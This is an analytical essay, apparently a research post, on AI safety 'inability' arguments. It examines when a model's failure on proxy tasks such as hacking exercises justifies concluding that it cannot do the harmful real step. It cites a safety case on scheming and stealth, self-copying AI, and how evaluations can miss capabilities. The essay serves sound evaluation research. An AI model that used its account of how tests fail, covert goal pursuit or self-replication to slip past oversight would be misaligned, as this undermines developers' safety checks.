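# Is the test task really easier than the harmful step? The difficulty assumption in AI inability arguments

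## What is an inability argument, and where does difficulty come into it?

An inability argument is the claim that an AI model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to do the harm, even without safeguards. AI developers make such arguments, explicitly or implicitly, when they decide whether to release a model. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice attack a power grid. It tests the model on hacking exercises that use practice systems with deliberate weaknesses, and the model fails almost all of them. The developer concludes that the model would give a novice no real help in attacking a grid, and releases it.

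Nothing the developer observed involved a power grid. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the exercises are easier than the attack, so a model that cannot do the exercises cannot carry out the attack either. People often reason this way about other people, and they are usually right. For example, a pianist who stumbles over scales will not get through a concerto. Whether the same reasoning holds for AI models is an empirical question.

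Evaluators use a threat model to describe who could cause the harm, by what steps and against what target. In the example, a novice uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in the systems that run a power grid. The real step is the action in the threat model that evaluators worry about and cannot safely test directly, which in the example is breaking into those systems. A proxy task is a safe, gradable task that they use in its place.

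A developer who says "our model could do this, but our filters would stop it" is making a control argument rather than an inability argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Safety Cases*, a report on how developers could justify releasing advanced AI. A diamond may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant (inability) or because the robber is in jail (control). *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives a strict version of the inability argument, in which the model could not do the dangerous thing even if it had the motive and nothing stood in its way.

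The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, says that any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe implicitly relies on an inability argument. OpenAI has since placed its GPT-6.2 models at the Critical level for hacking ability, as the blogger Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the argument no longer applies to their hacking ability. Anthropic still uses it for biology and chemistry. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 holds that the model falls short of the capabilities that the company associates with novel weapons.

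### Why evaluators use proxies

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do something terrible is to have it try. Clymer and colleagues rule this out as dangerous, since a successful test of whether a system can develop a biological weapon would produce one. Many other direct tests are illegal. Breaking into a utility's network without its consent, for example, is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds research ethics as a constraint, and concedes that performance on the acceptable substitutes does not always predict what happens in real settings.

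Cost can be an obstacle even when a test is safe and legal. Luca Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, sketches what a convincing test in biology might look like. In a randomised trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. When he wrote, no company had announced anything close to that. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the name "limit evals" for the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, and proposes that evaluators build cheaper tests around them. Success on the cheaper test should be a prerequisite for success on the limit eval, so that a model's failure on the first is strong evidence that it would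 fail the second.

Real intrusions are also hard to grade, because they can partly succeed in many ways and judging them takes experts and time. Capture-the-flag hacking exercises avoid this problem. The solver must recover a hidden string of characters, the "flag", from a target system, so a computer can score thousands of attempts by checking whether each one recovered the flag.

### The premises of the argument

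Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure for inability arguments, with six premises:

1. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if the system were unrestricted.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
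3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it for them, that is, train it further, for example on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will stay unable to do them throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the system.

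Most of this argument has little to do with difficulty. The premises on fine-tuning are about whether the developers got the model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues list several ways they might not. For instance, the system may be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations never show. The premise on deployment is about changes after release. Their example is a system that cannot help with a biological weapon at release but works out missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Clymer and colleagues also accept that the red team will miss things. Outsiders may build better scaffolding (software around a model that makes it more capable) than the red team thought of.

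Difficulty enters with the design of the proxy tasks. In one of the report's examples, the threat is terrorists who ask a chatbot for instructions, and the proxy is to score above 50% on a set of questions related to biological weapons. In another, the threat is an AI system that supports and copies itself on the internet, and the proxy is to open an account, without help, on an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In a third, the threat is a system that breaks into a laboratory's servers, and the proxy is to spot weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information. Each proxy looks like a small early piece of the larger task, and any person would find it easier than the whole.

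Clymer and colleagues do not argue for that last point. They only explain why a proxy is necessary and give an example. For fine-tuning, by contrast, they list possible failures and call for more research. But without the link between proxy and strategy, the other five premises show only that the system is bad at the proxy tasks.

Their remedy for what the red team misses also relies on difficulty. They say developers should demonstrate a "margin of safety", the gap in difficulty between the hardest task a system can do and the harmful act itself. Measuring this gap requires a scale that includes both tasks, but nobody has tested the harmful act.

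### From objective to score: a worked template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this structure to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a joint paper of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Security Institute. Their template is for a hypothetical system, and they say that some of its claims could turn out to be false.

They start from the objective that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split the risk into novel attacks, which they leave to monitoring after release, and conventional attacks, for which they write threat models (they say "risk models"). Each threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. There are seven levels of attacker, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several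 weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as dangerous if it gives this person enough uplift (improvement over what they could do without it) to reach the next level, the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

Evaluators use the threat model to design two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each suite has a score threshold that corresponds to the skill of a class of attacker. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search, ideally from experiments and otherwise from expert estimates. They then run the system on both suites, by itself or with a human helping, and check that it scores below the threshold on each.

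The template uses difficulty rankings at two points, one of which is the choice of threat models. Developers need to assess at least the "easiest" threat models, which Goemans and colleagues define as those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the system cannot enable these basic scenarios, the others are unlikely to be a serious concern. The AI Security Institute similarly reasons that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of harder ones.

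"Easiest" here means the least sophisticated attack, on a scale that rises with the skill of the human attacker. That order may not match how much the model has to contribute. A novice needs help with nearly everything, including which questions to ask, while an expert may need help with only one hard sub-problem. Righetti makes a related point about biology, that a model might correctly diagnose an expert's laboratory problem and still be of little use to a layperson who does not know what to ask. So a model could be of little help to beginners but valuable to professionals, and ruling out the "easiest" threat model would then be weak evidence against the others.

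The other point is the step from the exercises to the threat model. On the template's definition, the proxy tasks are adequate if the system's failure to reach the threshold in either suite implies that the threat model is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues suggest that this may hold because the exercises resemble the steps of the real attack, or because they strongly predict success at it for some other reason. They also object that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the system does badly on, and that combined scores may miss part of its real ability. They do not mention that the exercises might be harder for a system than the attack.

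*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* gives an example threshold of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task in a suite. Meeting a threshold this strict makes it nearly certain that the model fails the proxy tasks, but it doesn't strengthen the inference that a model that fails them would also fail the real step.

### Why failure seems to say more than success

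Righetti observed in 2024 that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but that a pass doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. He imagines the head of an AI company giving a model a series of biology tests. The model does well on a hard knowledge test, but knowing facts is not the same as getting an experiment to work. It then does badly at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which reassures the company. If it had passed, sceptics would have asked whether it could teach a beginner, and then whether it could do something else. Righetti worried that companies would respond to each pass by moving to a harder test and never reach one that justified costly precautions.

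OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, which reports the model's safety tests, states this asymmetry formally. It describes three hacking benchmarks and calls excelling at all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating in cyber capability. One reason it isn't sufficient is that the simulated networks contain no defenders who might interrupt an attack. To support "necessary", OpenAI examined severe past attacks and found that each required discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It then chose a benchmark for each skill. OpenAI found that attackers needed these skills, but it also has to assume that a model with the skills would do well on these particular benchmarks. Goemans and colleagues make the same assumption when they rule out a threat model because a model failed the test suite.

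The reassuring half of Righetti's observation, which he qualified with "probably", therefore depends on the tasks being correctly ordered by difficulty. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried to judge how much reassurance a real set of failures gave. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own, partly because it did badly on tests of stealth. The reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They judged this qualitatively because they thought numerical likelihoods too subjective to report.

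### Difficult for whom?

A task can be easier for people or easier for a given AI model. Researchers measure human difficulty by people's success rate or the time they need, and model difficulty by the model's success rate. An inability argument is a claim about a model, so the proxy task must be easier for that model than the real step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, state the underlying premise that a model likely cannot do harm with a capability it does not show in tests.

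Designers usually rely on human difficulty, meaning how hard a task is for people. OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert sorted its capture-the-flag exercises by whether they called for high-school, collegiate or professional skills. Goemans and colleagues set their thresholds from the scores of human non-experts and apprentices. Experts can estimate human difficulty and experiments can measure it, but nobody can directly measure how difficult the real step is for a model, which is why designers need a proxy.

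If one treats both the proxy task and the real step as things a model either can or cannot do, there are four possible results:

| Proxy task | Real step | What happens to the inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The developer cannot make it, and rightly so |
| Pass | Fail | The developer cannot make it, although the model is in fact harmless here; the cost is needless caution |
| Fail | Fail | The developer makes it, and the conclusion is true |
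| Fail | Pass | **The developer makes it, and the conclusion is false: this result breaks the argument** |

A developer sees only the left-hand column, so the two results that begin with a failed proxy look identical at release. Only the assumption that the proxy is easier than the harmful step rules out the bad one, where the model can still do the harmful step.

The GPT-5.5 Instant card contains a small example of the fourth result, if one practice task is treated as the proxy and another as the real step. OpenAI ran the model through 13 simulated network attacks. It failed one labeled "basic" but passed the "medium" one, which OpenAI describes as an expanded version of the basic scenario. The three other OpenAI models in the comparison passed both. If a developer had run only the basic scenario, it would have had grounds to conclude, wrongly, that the model could not complete the medium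 one. The evidence is thin, because a pass required only one success in 16 trials, and a model with a low success rate on both tasks could produce this pattern by luck.

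## What must be true for a failed proxy to rule out the real step?

Suppose a model fails a proxy task even though its developer did everything possible to help it pass. To conclude that the model would also fail the real step, the developer needs some connection between the two tasks. Three claims could supply one, and people easily run them together:

- The proxy is a necessary part of the real step, so any person or machine that does the step does the proxy along the way.
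- The proxy is easier than the real step for people.
- The proxy is easier than the real step for this model.

Designers can usually check only whether the proxy is easier than the real step for people, which does not establish that it is easier for a machine. Most people find it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator multiplies the numbers instantly and cannot recognise anyone. An evaluator who used face recognition as a proxy for arithmetic would wrongly conclude that the calculator cannot multiply.

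The claim that the proxy is part of the step is much stronger, because it holds for every solver. If each success at the step includes a success at the proxy, no solver can succeed more often at the step than at the proxy, whatever people find hard. But a stage that looks necessary may not be, as with standing before walking. *Child development with the D-score* (van Buuren, Eekhout and colleagues, 2022) reprints records from a classic study of how babies learn to walk. Two of the 21 babies, Martin and Max, skipped the standing stage and went from stepping to walking with help. They were also among the four earliest to walk alone, Martin at 50 weeks and Max at 54. A doctor who used the standing milestone as a proxy would have wrongly ruled out walking for both.

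The investigator visited every week or two, so she may have missed a brief standing phase. Every baby who walks holds itself upright, so some form of balance is necessary for walking, but the milestone on the checklist was narrower than that. A proxy task can go wrong in the same way when it tests one particular version of a skill and the real step needs only some version of it.

### Necessary for whom?

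Barnett and Thiergart set out the condition in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), which calls for developers to state and defend such assumptions to regulators. They write that an AI system's failure at the proxy shows it cannot do the more complex dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task.

The proxy is "necessary" in the logical sense if every system that can do the step can also do the proxy. This is true when the proxy is part of the step. It can also be true when the proxy is a separate task, and designers are roughly hoping for this when they pick something easier.

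Barnett and Thiergart point out that the argument fails if the system can do the dangerous task in a way nobody anticipated. This problem could affect the marketplace sign-up that Clymer and colleagues use as a proxy for an AI system's ability to support itself online. A system that cannot complete the sign-up might still earn money some other way, or persuade a person to open the account for it.

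Barnett and Thiergart think that whether evaluators can rule out such paths depends on who chooses the path. They consider the condition potentially justifiable for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to understand the possible paths to harm as well as the malicious actors do. That takes a lot of expertise, but people can have it. Evaluators who know every path that an attacker knows can look for a task that lies on all of them.

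Barnett and Thiergart do not see how to justify the condition for AI systems that act autonomously, because such a system may be able to cause harm in "inhuman ways" that don't use the skill the proxy tests. They develop this point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they argue that AI systems learn from different data than people do, and in different ways, so their abilities may differ radically from ours. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people miss, and evaluators cannot design a proxy for a route to harm that no one has thought of.

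Even for misuse, a failed proxy rules out the real step only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what the model can do. That is plausible when the attackers are amateurs, but less so when they are states, which have specialist staff and classified abilities. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer publishes them, evaluators lose most of their advantage over attackers.

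The distinction between misuse and autonomy also becomes less clear as models do more of the work. A person who acts on a model's advice chooses the route, and human attackers are a fair guide to what that person will try. But when someone hands the whole job to a model that plans and acts by itself, the model largely chooses the route, as an autonomous system would, so it hardly matters that a human had the bad intention. The argument for proxy validity is therefore strongest where the model is only an adviser.

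Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers use external validation, or adherence to a standard for proxy tasks, as evidence that their proxies and thresholds are adequate. However, they assume, without evidence, that adequate tasks and adequate thresholds make the proxies adequate overall. Outside reviewers may well spot a route that the designers forgot, but if they judge difficulty from their own experience, they will share the designers' blind spot about what is hard for a model.

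### Scales on which passing the hard task means passing the easy one

People who design exams and questionnaires have long had to decide when a result on one question allows a conclusion about another. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described the ideal case, now called a Guttman scale, in which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier item. For example, there are eight possible combinations of passes and failures in adding, multiplying and long division, but only four occur if the skills form a Guttman scale. A pupil can do none of them, only add, add and multiply, or do all three, so a pupil who can't add can't do long division either.

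A proxy and a real step make a two-item scale with four possible results. In a Guttman scale, every result is possible except the one where the model fails the proxy but can do the real step. Barnett and Thiergart's condition is therefore that the proxy and the real step form a Guttman scale for AI models.

The scale has to hold for AI models specifically, because a Guttman scale is a claim about a particular population. Arithmetic skills may form a good scale among schoolchildren partly because schools teach adding before long division. A model that learned these skills in a different order, or all at once, might not fit the same scale.

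Researchers call the excluded result a Guttman error. *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire*, an analysis of a survey scale, uses the term for any case where a respondent endorses a "harder" item more readily than an easier one. The violation rate in an inability argument applies the same idea only to the cases that matter for safety, measuring how often a model that can do the harder task fails the supposedly easier one.

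Real scales contain many such errors. *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2021) analyses a questionnaire in which 759 people with leg disorders agreed or disagreed with 15 statements about climbing stairs. The paper measures fit with a coefficient that equals 1 when there are no Guttman errors and 0 when there are as many as expected from unrelated items. The stairs questionnaire scored about 0.5, so it had roughly half the errors expected from unrelated items. By the usual guidelines that is a "medium" scale, which is good enough for ranking patients because adding up scores over many items makes errors on single items matter less. An inability argument may depend on one or two comparisons, which leaves much less room for error.

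### Difficulty as a number

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that replaces Guttman's strict rule with probabilities. Every solver has an ability and every item has a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7, so a solver one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one two units above passes 88% of the time. Unlike on a Guttman scale, an able solver sometimes fails an easy item, but this becomes rarer as the gap between ability and difficulty grows.

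In the Rasch model, as van Buuren and colleagues explain, the estimated difference in difficulty between two items does not depend on the abilities of the people who took the test. If this held across people and AI models, evaluators could measure the difficulty gap between two tasks on people and apply it directly to a model.

It holds only when the data fit the model, however, and test designers often make them fit. Van Buuren and colleagues note that when items fit poorly, one can either adopt a more general model or discard the items. They chose to discard items, which is reasonable for a child development scale because there are always other milestones to use. An evaluator cannot discard the real step for fitting poorly, and cannot find out whether it fits, because nobody has data on it.

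A weaker property would be enough for an inability argument. Under invariant item ordering, items keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability, apart from ties, even if the gaps between them change. Sijtsma and van der Ark report that whole sets of items rarely have this property. The stairs questionnaire didn't have it either. Its statement about climbing stairs "in a different way" had a different place in the order for patients with the lowest scores than for most patients.

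Which of two tasks is harder can depend on the solver's ability, because tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong solvers from weak ones. A common extension of the Rasch model gives each task a second number for this, called discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. As an invented example, suppose the proxy has difficulty 0 and a low discrimination of 0.5, perhaps because the test environment is fiddly and makes good solvers fail as well as bad ones, while the real step has difficulty 2 and a discrimination of 2. A solver with ability 0 passes the proxy 50% of the time and the step 2% of the time. A solver with ability 3 passes the proxy 82% of the time and the step 88% of the time. The order of difficulty measured on weak models can therefore reverse for stronger ones, even without any difference between humans and machines.

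### Items that are harder for one group

Test designers call it differential item functioning when an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, give the example of a maths question written in English, which a non-native speaker may find harder than a native speaker who is equally good at maths. In the Rasch model, the question then has a different difficulty for each group.

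The difficulty ordering in an inability argument can fail for the same reason when the two groups are people and AI models. A proxy may be much harder for a model than for people because it requires something that people do easily and the model does badly.

Comparing two groups at "equal ability" requires a common scale, which researchers set using anchor items that are equally hard for both groups. Henninger and colleagues warn that the results suffer if the anchors themselves favour one group, and it is difficult to say which tasks would qualify as anchors between a person and a language model. An inability argument does not need anchors, because it compares two tasks for the same model. If both tasks are three units harder for a model than for people, this is equivalent to the model having less ability, and the order of the two tasks stays the same. The order can reverse only if one task's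 difficulty shifts more than the other's.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such differences among AI models alone. They gave 102 language models the same 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages and estimated each problem's difficulty separately in each language. If translation made some languages harder overall but changed nothing else, the problems would keep the same order of difficulty. The 11 orders scored 0.54 for agreement, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some problems hardly changed position between languages, while others moved across almost the whole list.

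The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the comparison is between languages rather than between people and models. Some translations may also be bad. Still, the result is a reason for caution about proxies chosen because they resemble the real step. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes rating how similar a proxy is to the dangerous task along several dimensions, and checking that it predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks. A maths problem and its translation are about as similar as two tasks can be, yet a problem's place in the order of difficulty often changes when it is translated. A high similarity rating would not tell an evaluator which of two tasks is harder for a model, so the check on predictions matters more.

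### A worked inversion

The Rasch model lets us see how large a shift must be to reverse the order. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that for people the proxy has a difficulty of 0 and the real step a difficulty of 2. A person with an ability of 2 passes the proxy 88% of the time and does the real step half the time. Now take a model with an ability of 2.5. If the tasks are exactly as hard for the model as for people, it passes the proxy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.5)), which is 92%, and does the real step with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), which is 62%. The proxy is then easier for the model too, as the designers intended.

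Next, suppose the proxy is 3 units harder for the model than for people, but the real step is equally hard for both. The proxy's difficulty for the model is then 3, which is above the model's ability, so the chance of passing falls to 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. The model's chance of doing the real step is still 62%.

| | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for the model | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
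| Proxy, no shift | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Proxy, shifted | 0 | 3 | 38% |
| Real step | 2 | 2 | 62% |

This is an inversion because people find the real step harder and the model finds the proxy harder. The model's ability is the same in both versions of the example, and it does not affect the order. The order reverses whenever the proxy's extra difficulty for the model, minus any extra difficulty the real step has for the model, is larger than the gap between the tasks for people. Here the extra difficulty is 3 and the gap is 2. The order would also reverse if the proxy were as hard for the model as for people and the real step were 3 units easier for the model.

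A shift of 3 units is very large by the standards of human testing. According to Henninger and colleagues, the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, classifies a shift as large from 1.5 on its own scale. That is about 0.64 Rasch units, so the shift in the example is nearly five times the threshold. A shift of 0.64 units would not reverse the order here, because the tasks are 2 units apart, but it would if they were half a unit apart. Choosing a proxy much easier than the real step therefore gives an evaluator some protection, but how much depends on how far the tasks' relative difficulty differs between models and people. Differences between groups of people are a poor guide to that, since all the groups are human.

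Barnett and Thiergart raise a related worry about timing. Developers often test for "precursor" abilities, which should appear in a model before the dangerous ones do, and treat further training as safe until a precursor appears. This approach requires the dangerous ability to be sufficiently harder than the precursor. If the difference is smaller than expected, the dangerous ability may appear before the next round of tests. The two could also appear together, for example if the same improvement produces both.

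The example also shows why evaluators should allow more than one attempt. With a 38% success rate on the shifted proxy, the model fails ten independent attempts in a row less than 1% of the time. A larger shift can still mislead the developer. With a shift of 6 units, the model passes 3% of single attempts and fails ten in a row about 74% of the time, while it can still do the real step on 62% of attempts. Repeated attempts therefore protect against bad luck and modest shifts, but they help little when the proxy is very hard for the model.

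### How much should a failure reassure?

Few people would claim that an evaluation proves inability with certainty, but a failed proxy can still lower one's estimate that the model can do the real step. Bayes' rule gives the size of that reduction from three numbers, which are again illustrative.

Before the test, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can do the real step. Suppose also that a model that cannot do the step fails the proxy 90% of the time. (It passes the other 10% because the proxy is meant to be easier, so some harmless models will pass it.) The remaining number is the violation rate, *v*, the chance that a model that can do the real step fails the proxy anyway. The probability that the model can do the step, given that it failed the proxy, is

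0.2*v* / (0.2*v* + 0.8 × 0.9)

At a violation rate of 1%, this is 0.002 divided by 0.722, or about 0.3%. At 20% it is 0.04 divided by 0.76, or about 5%, and at 40% it is 0.08 divided by 0.80, or 10%.

The table's second column gives the ratio of 90% to the violation rate, which measures how strongly a failure points to inability. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer who starts by thinking the chances are even.

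| Violation rate | How many times likelier a failure is if the model cannot do the step | Chance it can do the step after a failure, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 5% | 18% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 10% | 31% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 50% |

If the violation rate is 90%, models that can do the step fail the proxy as often as models that cannot, so a failure provides no evidence about whether a model can do the step. If the rate is 0, the tasks form a perfect Guttman scale, and one failure shows that the model cannot do the step. Between these rates, a failure is always some evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger when the violation rate is lower.

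The developer's estimate before the test matters too. As models improve, each new one is presumably more likely to be capable of the real step, so failure on the same proxy should reassure a developer less each year. A developer who began at 50%, with a violation rate of 20%, would still think after the failure that there was almost a one-in-five chance the model was capable.

A violation rate needs a reference class, because a particular model either can or cannot do the real step. A rate of 20% means that, among many models and pairs of tasks like this one, models failed the easier task in a fifth of the cases where they could do the harder one. Evaluators can count such cases for pairs of harmless tasks, but they then have to assume that the pair they care about, which includes a task nobody can safely run, resembles the pairs they counted.

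One remedy is to use several proxies. Suppose there are two, each with a violation rate of 20%, and the model fails both. If the failures are independent, a capable model fails both only 4% of the time, and an incapable one fails both 81% of the time. The probability that the model can do the real step drops from about 5% after one failure to about 1.2% after two. Failing a third independent proxy would bring it to about 0.3%, the same as failing a single proxy with a violation rate of 1%.

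The calculation is very different if the same weakness causes both failures. For example, both proxies might require the model to work through a graphical interface, which it is bad at and which the real step does not require. A capable model that fails one proxy will then fail the other too, so the second failure adds no information and the probability stays at about 5%, as it would after failures on any number of proxies with the same flaw.

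Independence is also the standard assumption in the measurement theory above. Van Buuren and colleagues call it local independence, meaning that, for a solver of known ability, the chance of passing both of two items is the product of the chances of passing each. A shared weakness unrelated to that ability violates the assumption. Designers often build their proxies in the same style and run them in the same software, so multiplying the failure rates is unsafe without a reason to think that the failures have different causes.

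Evaluators can also lose the benefit of having many proxies if they favour the tasks that the system does badly on, as Goemans and colleagues feared. Suppose a developer tries five independent proxies, each with a violation rate of 20%, and bases its safety argument on one that the model failed. A capable model will fail at least one of the five about 67% of the time, and an incapable model almost always will. If the chance that the model can do the real step was 20% before testing, it is still about 14% afterwards, although the single reported failure would suggest 5%. This can happen without dishonesty if someone drops the proxies the model passed because they seemed too easy to be informative.

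## Why would anyone expect the proxy to be easier?

Nobody runs the harmful step, so evaluators who take a model's failure on the proxy as evidence that it would fail at the harmful step need a reason other than measurement to think the proxy is easier. Developers rarely state that reason. When they do, they say that the proxy is one part of the harmful step or a simplified version of it, or that the harmful step takes so many skills at once that a model with low general ability could not do it. These are reasonable assumptions about people, and often about models too.

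### One piece of the real step

When the proxy is a necessary part of the real step, a model's success rate on the whole can't exceed its success rate on the part, and is often much lower. Suppose a harm takes five stages. A model with an independent 80% chance of completing each stage completes all five 33% of the time. If it always completes four of the stages but completes the fifth only 5% of the time, it completes all five 5% of the time. So an evaluator who finds the hardest stage can test that stage and ignore the rest.

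Google DeepMind argued this way in 2025 when it said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and related fields because "it does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) quotes this passage and objects that the company published results on only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Only a low score on a test of the bottleneck itself would limit the model's chance of success at the whole process of making a weapon, and answering multiple-choice questions is not a stage in that process.

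The ceiling also assumes that the model gets as many tries in the test as in the real step. Someone using a model to do harm can repeat the step many times, as long as they can tell when it has worked. If the model succeeds on 10% of tries, it will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries about 88% of the time. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

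The argument has a larger gap when the threat is misuse, because the attacker can do parts of the harmful task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the resources and expertise that get the actor there. States, criminal groups and laboratories start with some rungs in place, so a model only has to supply the missing ones. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. A model cannot give an ordinary person enriched uranium, but a state that already has reactors and engineers might need help only with analysis and design.

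A model's failure on a test of one step therefore doesn't stop a group that can already do that step itself. Containment applies to the attacker and the model together, so the model's failure alone rules out the harmful task only when the attacker has nothing to contribute. An evaluator can still use containment, but has to specify the attacker and test the model on what that attacker lacks.

### A simplified version of the real step

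A real attack or laboratory project is long, some of the information is missing, and equipment and software malfunction. Tests leave out most of these difficulties. Leaving them out nearly always makes a task easier for people, so it is natural to expect the same for models.

Anthropic made this argument explicitly in 2025 about a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. In a passage of the Claude 4 system card that Stein-Perlman quotes, the company called the exercises "effective rule-out evaluations" and described consistent success at them as "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help in cyber operations. It reasoned that real systems typically run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated intrusion attempts. System cards don't usually both claim that a test is easier than the real task and explain why.

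Biology gives the argument some support. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a piece of virus work, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the multi-stage work. This fits the expectation that doing the work is harder than writing the protocol. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post used similar reasoning to defend the companies' very high pass marks. He thought much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness comes from long-term memory and continued learning, which the tests don't require.

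A test format can add difficulties as well as remove them. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic and other developers use, includes questions with images. A model that knows the virology but misreads the photograph gets the question wrong, although a person at a laboratory bench could describe to it what they see. Models have had weaknesses of this kind. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts Gemini 2.5 Pro far above the average of human experts in a maths competition and below the human average on visual puzzles. Recent models score far above experts on the virology test, so it is no longer a worry, but on a similar test a developer could wrongly conclude that a model lacks knowledge when it has only misread the images.

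Automatic grading adds another difficulty. A grader that checks answers by fixed rules can reject a working approach that its designers didn't think of, whereas in nature or on a real computer system, anything that works counts. Anthropic says that in a test where models try to design DNA that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening, the scoring may exclude some approaches that could be valid and pass some designs that would not work.

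Simplifying a task can also remove easy ways to solve it. The designer of a hacking exercise closes off shortcuts that would spoil it and gives the solver one target with one intended flaw. A real attacker may be able to choose the most weakly defended of many targets. So an exercise can be shorter and cleaner than a real intrusion but still harder for a model that is good at searching widely and bad at the particular puzzle. Arguing that a proxy is easier because it is simplified therefore requires a list of what the format adds as well as a list of what it leaves out. Developers usually publish only the list of what it leaves out, if they publish either.

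### Low general ability

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, give the clearest version of the argument from breadth. They describe a model's abilities as a floor, the general level it reaches across many kinds of task, with spikes in areas where it does much better. They write that complex catastrophic actions "rarely rely on a single narrow skill". Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, coding and domain knowledge together. A very uneven model may be unable to carry out a plan across several fields without people to fill its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to slip out of human control.

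They also suggest a rough threshold for this floor. A model whose floor stays at "Emerging", a low level on a published scale of progress towards general AI, is less likely to have significant effects on safety or society, even if it is very strong in a few areas, because having any impact probably requires some minimum of memory or planning. If they are right, a broad test of general ability would be a useful proxy for almost any complicated harm, and a model that loses track of a ten-step plan would hardly need a test on pathogens.

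But the paper uses the floor mainly to forecast. A rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, so developers should watch both. Morris and colleagues warn that watching the floor alone could leave people "surprised by jagged spikes of capabilities" (jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities compared with the usual human pattern). One of their examples is an unexpected jump in a model's ability to find software flaws, which could compromise power grids or banks before defenders were ready. They say it "remains to be seen" whether a middling floor combined with the right spikes could bring risks that people had expected only from more general systems.

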